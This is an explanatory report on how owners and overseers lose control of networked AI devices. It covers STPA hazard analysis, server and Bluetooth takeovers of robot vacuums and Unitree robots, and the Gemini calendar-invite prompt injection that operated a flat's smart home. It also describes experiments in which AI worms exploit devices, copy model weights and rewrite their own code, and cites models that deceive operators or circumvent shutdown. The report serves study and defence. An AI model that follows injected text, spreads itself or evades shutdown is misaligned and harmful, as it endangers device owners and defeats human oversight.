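# Intelligent terminals and loss of control: what safety supervision of networked AI devices requires

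## What an intelligent terminal is and what losing control of it means

An intelligent terminal is a networked end device whose AI can perceive, decide and act. The term translates a phrase from Chinese regulation. It covers phones whose assistants order dinner, speakers that control a flat's lights and locks, cars, household robots and controllers on production lines. Unlike an ordinary appliance, which is controlled by a button or a timer, an intelligent terminal has an AI model that chooses part of the action, often with help from a server that the owner never sees. The people responsible for the device therefore need some way to watch it, keep it within bounds and stop it, which is the task of safety supervision. The supervisor may be the user, a remote operator, the maker, a network operator, a regulator or an automatic system.

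### The device and where its AI runs

赛迪研究院 (2026), a research institute under China's industry ministry known in English as CCID, reports that the national standard of May 2026 defines an AI terminal as a product that completes particular tasks and can actively perceive and understand, interact in several modes such as speech and images, provide intelligent services, and learn. The State Council's "AI+" opinion of August 2025 lists connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home devices and wearables as terminals. Whether the term covers factory equipment is less clear, since the government work report of 2025 lists smart manufacturing equipment separately from terminals. But an AI controller in a factory perceives, decides and acts as a robot does, and 赛迪研究院's *端侧大模型安全风险与治理研究* (2025), a study of the security of on-device models, counts it as an intelligent terminal.

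Many of these devices carry an agent, an AI system that pursues a task through its own sequence of actions, such as operating apps or moving a robot. On phones, according to the study, the agent typically takes a screenshot, interprets it, and simulates taps through the accessibility permission. That permission exists to help disabled users, and it lets software read everything on the screen and press anything on it. In an industrial example, a computer at an inspection station judges each product by camera and adjusts the machines upstream accordingly, in a closed loop with no person involved.

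The AI in an intelligent terminal usually runs in two places, on the device and on a server. A large model does not fit on a phone, so engineers shrink it by storing its parameters as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers, cutting connections that contribute little, or training a small model to imitate the large one. The small model on the device handles frequent, simple requests that need a quick answer, while harder requests go over the network to a large model on a server. 赛迪研究院 reports that many phones with "on-device" AI still interpret commands and screenshots in the cloud. This split matters for supervision because a device may lose the ability to handle harder requests when the connection drops, and the maker can change the model on the server without touching the device.

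### What China's grading standard measures

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese ministries and agencies published GB/Z 177-2026, a nine-part standard that grades AI terminals by intelligence. SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* (2026), a bulletin from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists the standard's first seven product types: mobile terminals (phones and tablets), microcomputers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. The levels are L1 (response), L2 (tool), L3 (assistance) and L4 (collaboration). Requirements for L4 are to follow once the technology matures.

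*AI Agent 手机下半场，“国标”L3只是起点* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), explains the test for phones using a request to arrange a weekend in Hangzhou. An L1 phone carries out one explicit step, such as setting an alarm for Saturday morning. An L2 phone can look up the weather and draft an itinerary. An L3 phone must ask the user when something is unclear, break the job into steps, arrange them, and remember the user's lasting preferences. It must also succeed in at least 80% of typical test scenarios. The first results came out on 17 July 2026, and Leikeji (2026) counted 66 products from 17 companies at L3.

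These grades do not measure safety. The standard groups abilities under perception, cognition, execution, memory and learning, none of which covers stopping or failing safely. A phone can pass while failing one task in five, and a success rate does not distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. The labels can also be mistaken for the levels used for self-driving cars, which depend on who must take over and who is responsible for an accident, as 极客公园 points out. The terminal levels measure how complex a task the system can manage. If anything, a higher grade increases the need for supervision, because an L3 device reaches further into other apps than an L1 device.

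The document is guidance, and makers submit products voluntarily, but it may still come to matter commercially. SESEC expects the pilots with leading firms and a planned product catalogue to work as informal gatekeeping, and 赛迪研究院 suggests that local governments could scale trade-in subsidies by level. Makers would then have a reason to make their products more intelligent, but any duty to keep them controllable has to come from other rules, which in China are separate rules for devices that carry agents. Household robots are not among the seven types. 天极网's *智能家电新国标实施* (2026) places companion and housework robots at the top of a separate five-level scale for smart appliances, in force since 1 May 2026. An "L3" on a washing machine and an "L3" on a phone are therefore grades on different scales.

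### The control loop of a household robot

An imaginary household robot carrying a pan of soup from the cooker to the table shows how control works. Its sensors measure the state of the kitchen. Its AI, which runs partly on board and partly on a server, turns those measurements into commands. Its actuators, the motors in its wheels and gripper, carry out the commands and change the kitchen, which the sensors then measure again. This is the inner loop. In a slower, outer loop, the owner watches the robot, directly or through an app, and can send it a new instruction or tell it to stop. The owner controls the AI through the outer loop, while the AI controls the motors through the inner one. A communication link connects the two loops.

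Each part can fail. Steam can fog the camera, so that the robot doesn't detect a child who has just walked in. The model can interpret "clear the table" as including the owner's pills. The gripper can jam, so that a correct command to let go has no effect. The router can restart, which cuts the robot off from its server and the owner off from the stop button, while the app still shows the last image it received, with no sign of a problem. The owner can also be asleep when the robot needs to be stopped.

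An owner can also lose control when nothing breaks. Suppose the app shows the kitchen with a delay of three seconds, as its designers intended, and the robot crosses the kitchen in two. Every part meets its specification, but the owner still cannot prevent a collision. Older methods of hazard analysis are designed to find a faulty component, and there is none here. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers have used in safety-critical industries for decades, examines the commands instead. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to systems that contain AI. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them, then draws the control structure, then asks how each command in it could be unsafe, and finally looks for causes.

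A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing when the situation needs it, it comes when the situation does not need it, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong time. For the robot with the soup, the four look like this at each level of control:

| Unsafe control action | Command from the AI to the motors | Stop command from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The robot does not brake for the child | Nobody presses stop, or the command never arrives |
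| Unneeded | The gripper opens in mid-carry | A false alarm halts the robot in the only doorway during a fire |
| Mistimed | The robot brakes after it has hit the child | The command arrives once the soup is on the floor |
| Wrong duration | The gripper lets go before the pan is fully on the table | The stop expires while a hand is still under the wheel |

The right-hand column matters because in STPA a stop is a command like any other and can do harm in all four ways, though people tend to treat a stop button as inherently safe. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to cause particular trouble with AI, since a machine may act much faster than the person meant to correct it.

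The paper's detailed STPA prompts cover only the simplest arrangement, a human controlling a process that contains an AI, during normal operation. They do not cover automated controllers that themselves contain AI, groups of interacting agents or malicious people, all of which intelligent terminals regularly involve. The paper also did not compare STPA with other methods, and it states that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. STPA is therefore a good way to look for hazards in a device, but finding none does not show that the device is safe.

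### Competing definitions of loss of control

In safety engineering, as Barrett and colleagues present it, control of a system has been lost once the system operates outside its safety constraints, the bounds within which it must stay. The usefulness of this definition is limited by the quality of the list of constraints.

Two recent definitions of loss of control are based on what people intended or can still control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security studies centre (CISS), found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. It proposed that control is lost when either the system fails to operate according to the objectives people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. A separate entry on "behavioural loss of control" describes an agent that leaves its preset course, with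 unpredictable physical consequences, which fits robots better than chatbots. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report of the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, use a stricter definition, under which the system must have departed from its authorised constraints so far that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcomes.

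The definitions differ even on ordinary events. Suppose the robot mistakes a letter for rubbish and throws it away, but stops the moment its owner objects. This is loss of control by the Tsinghua definition but not by the American one. For a safety engineer, it depends on whether anybody had written down that the robot must not discard letters. Now suppose the robot behaves perfectly through a night when the network is down and nobody could have stopped it. The second half of the Tsinghua definition counts this as loss of control. The American definition does not, because the robot never misbehaved. For the safety engineer, it depends on whether the constraints require that a supervisor can always stop the robot, as they should.

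Definitions written with the most advanced AI in mind fit devices poorly. The International AI Safety Report's definition, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, covers AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. This excludes a robot under a burglar's command, because the burglar controls it. The definition in a United States Senate bill of September 2025 is too broad. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' summary, it includes behaviour contrary to human instruction, which, taken by itself, would cover a smart speaker that mishears its owner.

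For devices in homes and plants, the most workable definition stays close to the one in the American report. Loss of control is a state in which the people responsible for a device can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what it does. Ordinary errors that the owner can correct with a simple instruction do not count. The burglar's robot counts because the burglar is not responsible for it, and the night without a network counts too. Including that night means that a robot vacuum cleaner alone in a house with no signal also counts. This seems acceptable, since such a state may be brief and nearly harmless. How bad it is depends on how long it lasts and what the device could do in the meantime.

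### Malfunction, takeover and an AI that works against its supervisors

In the first line of the table, a stop command has no effect. This could have three quite different causes, which all look the same to someone in the kitchen.

The first kind of loss of control is malfunction, such as when the link is down, the gripper has jammed, or the model has misread the scene. Nothing is deliberately keeping the owner out. Spare sensors, timers and simple mechanical limits help, and engineers can estimate how often parts fail.

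An intruder may also take over the device, which then works as built but follows the intruder's orders. A spare sensor doesn't prevent this, and failure statistics are little help in predicting what an opponent who looks for the weakest point will do. Proof of identity, encryption and a way to lock the intruder out again do help.

In the remaining case, the AI itself acts against its supervisors or bypasses them. In Barrett and colleagues' kill switch example, a system whose goals differ from the intended ones obeys commands only when doing so does not interfere with its own goals. Identity checks do not catch this, because the software is exactly what the maker shipped. The stop mechanism has to work through something the AI cannot influence. AI programs that copy themselves to other machines without human help are an extreme form of this case.

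Unlike the evidence for the other two cases, the evidence for the third concerns general-purpose AI, chiefly language models and the agents built on them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collect cases from experiments and deployed products in which such models deceived operators or circumvented shutdown mechanisms. Phones and robots increasingly run on these models, so the findings are relevant to them, but the findings do not show how often a device such as a robot vacuum cleaner will behave this way.

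Real incidents can combine the three cases. For example, a fault may let an intruder in. It then helps to ask whether a broken part, a person or the AI is currently keeping the supervisor from regaining control. An owner who has muted every warning is in a worse position in all three cases, so inattention does not count as a fourth.

### Why a fleet differs from a single device

The discussion so far has concerned one robot, but makers sell intelligent terminals in very large numbers. China produced 298 million smartphones and more than 4.4 million service robots in the first quarter of 2026, according to 中評社's *人工智能終端 迎來“體檢表”* (2026). Devices that share a maker's software, servers or update channel form a fleet and can fail together.

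A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this changes. Suppose a fleet has *N* = 1,000,000 robots, each with a probability *p* = 0.001 of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, as with worn bearings, the expected number per day is *Np* = 1,000, and the standard deviation is √(*Np*(1 − *p*)), or about 32. Between 900 and 1,100 robots fail on nearly every day, and a repair service can plan for that. Now suppose instead that a single fault in the shared software makes every robot fail at once, with the same daily probability of 0.001. The expected number per day is still 1,000, but on most days no robots fail, and about once in three years all million fail within the same hours. In both cases an individual owner's robot fails about once in three years, but the maker, the hospitals and the regulator face very different situations.

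Real fleets lie between these extremes, and each of the three cases can move them towards the worse one. A faulty update causes the same malfunction in every device that receives it. An intruder who gets into the maker's server controls every device that takes commands from it. If a model has a bad disposition, every copy has it too. The maker can also send a fix through the shared channel, as long as it still controls that channel.

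### The safe state

When something goes wrong, the supervisor needs to put the device into what engineers call a safe state, a condition in which it poses no unacceptable danger. For a kettle, this means switching it off. The safe state is less obvious for the robot with the soup, because cutting the power may open the gripper, and a two-legged robot falls over without power. It would be safer for the robot to set the pan down on the nearest flat surface and stand still, but that requires working motors, some battery charge and at least one accurate sensor. The safe state depends on what the device is doing and which of its parts still work.

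Whether a stop command is safe also depends on how many devices it stops at once. One delivery robot that stops on a pavement is a nuisance, but a command that stops ten thousand at the same second creates a danger, because some of them will be on crossings and in front of ambulance bays.

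## How devices escape their owners' control today: faults, misread instructions and hijacking

Owners lose control of intelligent terminals in four main ways. Two are malfunctions. A part or a program can fail, or the AI can misread an instruction or carry it out by means the owner would never accept. The other two are takeovers. An intruder can get in through the maker's servers or a weakly protected wireless connection, or the AI can treat text or images from outside as commands. In the latter case, the intruder never logs in anywhere, and the device's own AI gives the orders. In none of the cases below did an AI work against its supervisors.

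### Faults in hardware and software

A device can escape its owner's control through a fault alone, without an intruder. 赛迪研究院 describes a 2020 flaw involving Xiaomi's home cameras that let ordinary users see pictures from other families' homes on a Google Nest Hub, a smart display. Nobody was hurt, but a family could stop strangers from looking in only by unplugging the camera.

Faults in robots can injure people, and the cause can be hard to establish. Suppose a humanoid robot swings its arm into a bystander. A sensor in the elbow may have reported the wrong angle, making the motor push hard to correct an error that did not exist. The AI may have failed to detect the person, or a remote operator may have commanded the movement. A video of the accident would look the same in each case. To identify the cause, an investigator needs a timestamped log of the sensor readings, commands and motor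 responses, and the manufacturer may be the only one able to read it.

Research on robot safety does not show how often such injuries happen. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 500 papers relevant to AI that acts in the physical world. They describe how an error in perception, such as a misclassified object, leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action. A fogged camera can cause the first error, and so can an attacker. But they sort the resulting dangers, which include collisions and injuries, mostly by type of attack, so their survey cannot show how often robots hurt people when nobody is attacking. News reports cannot show this either, because calculating an injury rate also requires the number of hours that robots work without an accident.

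Not every serious fault injures someone. Some faults stop a whole fleet, as when robotaxis stall in traffic.

### Misread instructions

Misread instructions are probably the most common of these failures. They will cause some of the task failures that China's L3 grade allows in a phone. Most do not count as loss of control, because the owner notices and corrects the device. The exceptions are those that lead to actions nobody can undo, such as a payment to the wrong person. On a phone, the possible damage depends largely on which apps the agent is allowed to operate.

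A device can also understand the goal but choose an unacceptable way to reach it. A robot told to dry the kitchen floor quickly might use the owner's coat. More intelligence does not automatically prevent this, because the robot also has to know what the owner would object to.

A misread instruction is hard to detect afterwards because nothing has broken and the log records a valid command that the motors carried out correctly. An investigator can find the mistake only by comparing the action with what the owner meant, so the log has to contain the original instruction. Owners also have little reason to report a mistake they have already corrected.

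Li and colleagues review research showing that people who give instructions to robots driven by language models can get around the robots' safeguards and make them carry out prohibited actions.

### Text and images from outside

In August 2025, three security researchers demonstrated how a stranger could use an AI assistant to control someone's home. WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes how, in a Tel Aviv flat, the lights went out, the shutters on four windows rolled up together, and the boiler switched on, though none of the residents had asked for this. The cause was text in a calendar invitation, which Google's assistant Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming events.

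Specialists call this indirect prompt injection. A language model receives both its user's request and the material it looks up as text, with no reliable boundary between them. If a calendar entry contains something that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. In Tel Aviv, the assistant failed by passing on a stranger's command as if it came from the owner, while the lights, shutters and boiler all worked properly. In hazard analysis, this counts as an unneeded command.

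The demonstration involved only one flat, and the researchers controlled how long it lasted. However, their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), stresses that the underlying weakness was in a product already on the market. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reports that they told Google before presenting the work at Black Hat, a security conference, and relays a description of such attacks as "exceedingly rare". Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reports that Google says it has fixed the specific flaws, but quotes experts who expect similar ones to remain a serious risk. This is plausible, because blocking one harmful invitation does not give the model a general way to identify who wrote the text it processes.

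The harm depends on what the assistant can operate and when. Opening the shutters while the family is at home is a nuisance, but opening them in an empty ground-floor flat makes a burglary easier.

Images can also mislead a device, usually by a different mechanism. An altered road sign, for example, may make a car's AI see the wrong sign, so that the car responds correctly to a sign that is not there. A survey by Li and colleagues lists 29 methods for deceiving machine vision. Fifteen change the digital image, which requires access to the camera's data, and the other 14 use physical objects or light. The survey gives real-world data as the test material for only four of the 29. Most of the rest were tested on standard image collections or in driving simulators. The research therefore shows that machine vision is fragile, but not that people are attacking devices on the street this way.

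### Access through the maker's servers

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that he used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and built his own remote-control app. When the app logged in with his robot's digital key, roughly 7,000 robots responded.

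On 10 February Azdoufal repeated this for a journalist. Within nine minutes his laptop had listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries. Each robot sent a message every three seconds with details such as its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning and the obstacles it had met. DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers, brought the total to more than 10,000 devices. Azdoufal also obtained an accurate floor plan of another journalist's home using only the serial number of the robot there. He said he had also been able to steer the robots and to watch and listen through them, and that he had tested this with a friend. DJI had blocked this access by the time of the demonstration, but he could still open his own robot's video without the PIN that was supposed to protect it.

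The servers checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer but did not check which robots belonged to him. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) explains that each device exchanges messages with a central server on its own channels, and that a customer should be able to open only his own device's channels. Encryption did not help, because it protected the messages in transit, and the server itself sent them to the wrong customer. The failure was in the outer loop, where the server accepted a stranger as the owner, while the sensors, AI and motors in the robots' own control loops all worked.

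Accounts differ on who found the flaw first. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* states that a routine internal review found it in late January and that two independent researchers then reported it as well. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it on its own. The owners could not have noticed, because the intrusion did not interfere with the cleaning.

DJI installed a first fix on 8 February, but it did not reach all the servers. Two days later, the company told The Verge that it had resolved the issue the previous week. About half an hour after that statement, thousands of robots appeared on Azdoufal's screen. DJI issued a second update the same day, and by the next morning his app could no longer reach any robot, including his own. By DJI's account, the flaw remained open for more than a week after the company found it. It is unknown how long the flaw had existed before that, because DJI's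 statements do not include a starting date.

It is also unclear whether anybody misused the flaw. DJI told The Verge that nearly all of the activity it identified came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". On its web page, DJI does not mention the exceptions and says it found no evidence that user data was misused. Outsiders cannot check either statement without the server records.

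The same page lists three security certifications that the Romo already held, including one to ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices. They evidently did not rule out a serious fault on the server. *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (Campbell, 2026) describes privacy as a theme of the Romo 2, the successor that DJI launched in September 2026.

In 2024, hackers also took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners and used them to chase pets and shout racist insults, according to The Verge.

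The maker can also use its access against the owner's wishes. TechRadar's *DIY hack exposes massive flaw in DJI Romo vacuums* mentions an engineer who found that his iLife A11 vacuum cleaner was continuously sending data to its manufacturer. After he blocked the data, the company disabled the robot remotely, and he later got it working without the company's servers. Whether this was a loss of control depends on whose control matters, since the maker, which is one of the parties responsible for the device, could stop it at any time, but the owner could not use it until he restored it.

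### Weak wireless interfaces in robots

Romo's flaw was on a server, but a device can also let intruders in directly. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the flaw affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. Owners set up a robot's Wi-Fi over a Bluetooth connection, which relied on secret keys that were built into the robots' software and had become public. Anyone within radio range could therefore take complete control of a robot.

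As a demonstration, the researchers published an attack that only restarts the robot. Makris warned that an intruder could do much more, such as secretly collecting data while preventing the owner from installing new software. He and Finisterre also thought one infected robot might be able to infect others nearby.

Unitree has not published the number of vulnerable robots. Unitree (2026) reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, a figure that excludes four-legged models and earlier years. Few of the humanoids were probably in ordinary homes. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* cites a report that 74% of the company's humanoid sales in 2025 went to universities, research institutions and individual developers. But some robots work in more sensitive places. Makris was concerned about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were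 testing, and he said the force had ignored his attempts to warn it.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them "in the near future". The flaw therefore stayed open for at least four months after Unitree could have known about it. In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth, but said they would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly.

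The two cases differ in how far an intruder can reach and how easily the maker can fix the problem. Azdoufal could see robots on other continents from his home in Barcelona, whereas an attacker had to be near a Unitree robot. But DJI could repair its servers without changing the vacuum cleaners themselves, while every Unitree robot needs new software. An intruder with complete control of a robot can also interfere with both of its control loops by changing the commands to the motors and blocking the owner's stop command. If the intruder also blocks updates, the maker loses its usual means of repair.

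SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over a version of the G1 in 2026. One of them again starts from Bluetooth. An earlier flaw in the Go1, an older four-legged robot, allowed remote surveillance without a login, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. In TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree instead attributed the problem to hackers who had illegally obtained a management key for an outside cloud service that the robot used.

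The G1 also sends data when nobody is attacking it. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found permanent connections over which the robot transmitted its state and sensor data to external servers without the user's explicit consent. The owner therefore cannot limit everything the robot does, even though these transmissions don't cause it to move.

### How reliable the record is

The evidence is strongest for unauthorized access through servers and wireless links. The Romo and Unitree cases prove that the flaws existed, and the Ecovacs hijackings and botnets such as Kimwolf show that criminals exploit weaknesses in devices. Misread instructions are probably more common but mostly go unreported. The takeover of a home by calendar invitation is known from a demonstration. Mechanical and software faults must be routine in any large fleet, but these cases are not enough to estimate how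 often AI-driven robots injure people.

Published figures usually count the devices that an intruder could have reached, which can be far more than the number an intruder actually used. About 7,000 Romos could have been reached, but actual use consists of the researchers' tests and DJI's handful of possible exceptions. A database that records "7,000 devices" as incidents wrongly suggests that intruders used all of them.

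The monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, illustrates the difficulty. Its entry on the Romo, *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), has a summary written by AI and classifies the flaw as a malfunction of an AI system, although the fault was in the server's permission check and did not involve the robots' AI. The monitor also includes the Tel Aviv demonstration, under *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025). The summary makes clear that researchers staged it, but a simple count of entries would combine this experiment with a flaw that exposed thousands of real homes.

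Details also change as outlets repeat each other. The Verge counted 10,000 devices, including power stations, but a post reproduced in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* described them as more than 10,000 robots. TechRadar wrote that Azdoufal had received other vacuums' private keys, whereas The Verge reported that he had needed only his own. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, took the number of robots from Popular Science. A dozen articles on the Romo may therefore contain little more than one journalist's observations and DJI's statements.

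The number of published flaws also depends on which robots researchers choose to examine. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that they concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A competitor with no published flaws may have safer robots, or its robots may cost too much for an independent researcher to buy and take apart. Unitree's long list of flaws is therefore poor evidence that other makers do better, although it is good evidence about Unitree's own robots.

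Systematic testing avoids part of this problem. In 2025, South Korean government agencies reported on the security of several robot vacuum cleaners. According to The Verge, they found that hackers could watch through the camera of a Dreame model and steal photos from an Ecovacs and a Narwal. The Samsung and LG models received high marks, and a Roborock did fine. Because these results include the robots that passed, they allow a fair comparison between makers, unlike a collection of news reports. A similarly complete count of accidents would require makers to report even those that nobody outside the company has noticed.

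## AI programs that copy themselves from device to device

A self-replicating AI system installs working copies of itself, or of its underlying model, on other machines without human help. Researchers have tested such systems in isolated networks, but none is known to be operating outside human control. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as writing in October 2026 that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Anthropic's warning focused on household devices, many of which are easy to break into because their makers saved money on security, sold them for illegal streaming, or have since gone out of business.

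### What AI adds to worms and botnets

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Its creators had chosen beforehand how it would break into machines. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that every worm so far has carried a fixed set of attacks, so owners could interrupt its spread by fixing the vulnerabilities those attacks relied on.

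Botnets have a similar limitation. In 2016 criminals used one called Mirai, made up of routers, cameras and other everyday equipment, to attack Sony's PlayStation Network and Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. The attack on Dyn cut off many people in the United States and parts of Europe from Amazon, GitHub and PayPal. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of Mirai, says that it ran on several kinds of chip, but that each new kind took human work, if only to recompile the malware. Kimwolf, a newer botnet, is also hard-coded.

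An AI worm's language model would itself examine an unfamiliar machine, look for a weakness, write an attack for it, and try something else if the attack failed. Rare devices would lose the protection they now have. A criminal has little reason to spend a week attacking a brand of oven that only 500 households own, but a worm that runs on stolen computers costs its author nothing extra per device.

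An AI worm may also lack a central server. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), many botnets take orders from servers that investigators can seize or block, and WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its code contained an accidental kill switch. Anthropic's main concern is what it calls a weight-based replicator, which carries the model's weights (its parameters) and runs them on the machines it captures. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes another variant, which steals people's credentials for commercial AI services and uses the models there. The AI company can stop that variant by closing the accounts.

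### How well AI adapts to unfamiliar machines

Britain's AI Security Institute did early work on the separate skills that self-replication requires. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the developer's control, installing them elsewhere and staying there. The five leading models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the component skills and were improving rapidly.

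In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, released an AI worm into an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and simple networked devices. The worm used a freely downloadable model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human intervention. On average, the worm installed itself on 20.4 of the 33 machines, and its copies made further copies for up to seven generations.

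Most individual attempts failed. In 954 attempts, the worm identified the right weakness 785 times, gained full control 346 times and started a working copy 306 times, or in about a third of attempts. When it identified the weakness but could not use it, the usual reason was a mistake in the attack code, such as a misplaced quotation mark. Retrying made up for many of these failures. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The actual gain from retrying is smaller because every attempt failed on some machines, but the worm could always send another copy to try again.

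The worm also exploited flaws that were published after its model was trained. The team included three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and let the worm read public advisories about them. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. If a device gets its updates months late, or never, an attacker could use each published advisory as instructions for breaking into it.

The cheap devices in the experiment could not run the model, so the worm's copies on them sent requests to captured machines with a graphics processor. Only five of the 33 machines were set up to run the model. A defender who disconnected all of those, and any machines outside the network that were serving the worm, would leave the other copies with nothing to direct them. Guan and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the worm's resilience when they write that it survives the loss of any subset of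 its machines because the remaining copies share the work and can recapture a cleaned machine. Finding the machines that run the model may be more useful than cleaning many cheap devices such as cameras.

The test conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers gave the worm ready-made tools for installing copies. In the main runs, a shared pool of processors supplied all the computing for the model. The team tested separately whether the worm could set up its model on a newly captured machine, and it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The results therefore show how well such a worm can exploit a weak machine once it has found one, but not how fast it would find weak machines among well-protected ones. David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not take part, called the work a "wake-up call"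 in Scientific American.

Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers therefore kept their containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it. They also checked each machine independently because they could not trust the worm's logs. Similarly, an infected television box's own report that it is clean is very weak evidence.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, obtained comparable results with other models. A model with 27 billion parameters, running on one data-centre processor, copied itself in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, but it was copying the weights of a smaller, freely available model, not its own. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results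 in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Homes rarely have any monitoring, so his objection applies less to them.

### What ran on cheap hardware

The models in these experiments needed processors that no household appliance contains. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, investigated to what extent a worm could operate without them. It published its report on 12 October 2026, and *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, in Tom's Hardware, describes the results in detail.

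In one test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to set up the software that runs a language model on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, from small Nvidia boards to Apple computers and servers. It succeeded on eight. In another test, the team connected 15 off-brand Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

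Anthropic ran the spreading test with different models, on eight virtual Android devices in Google's cloud, each with a maintenance interface left open without a password. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other freely downloadable model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the virtual devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on each of them.

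GLM-5.2 therefore did not replicate itself. It installed a model about a ninetieth of its size and remained on its own server, so switching off that server would have ended the spread. The small models could set themselves up on varied hardware, and a mid-sized model could run on household television boxes, but no single model did all of this. Tom's Hardware makes the same distinction. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the remote controlling model and the simplified set-up among the critics' main objections.

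Bailey told Engadget that "self-replicating" is "somewhat of a misnomer" for a model divided among many devices. He expects a real AI botnet to put only a small program on most devices, which would take instructions from elsewhere in the network. The Toronto worm was similar, in that a few machines ran the model and many did not. Such a botnet could not be shut down from a single point, but some of its machines would matter much more than others.

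### Speed, size and growth

At 0.39 tokens a second, the fifteen television boxes need about 43 minutes (1,000 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2,560 seconds) to write 1,000 tokens, roughly a page and a half of text. An agent that has to examine a device and write and correct an attack may need far more. If it needed 100,000 tokens (an invented figure), the boxes would work for about three days on a single target. That gives a defender plenty of time to react if a person or program is watching for attacks. Each box also holds only part of the model, so an owner who unplugs one stops all fifteen, unless another box holds the same part.

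Moving the model takes time as well. With each parameter stored in four bits, half a byte, a model of 26 billion parameters occupies 13 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 megabits a second, the transfer takes

13 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 10,400 seconds,

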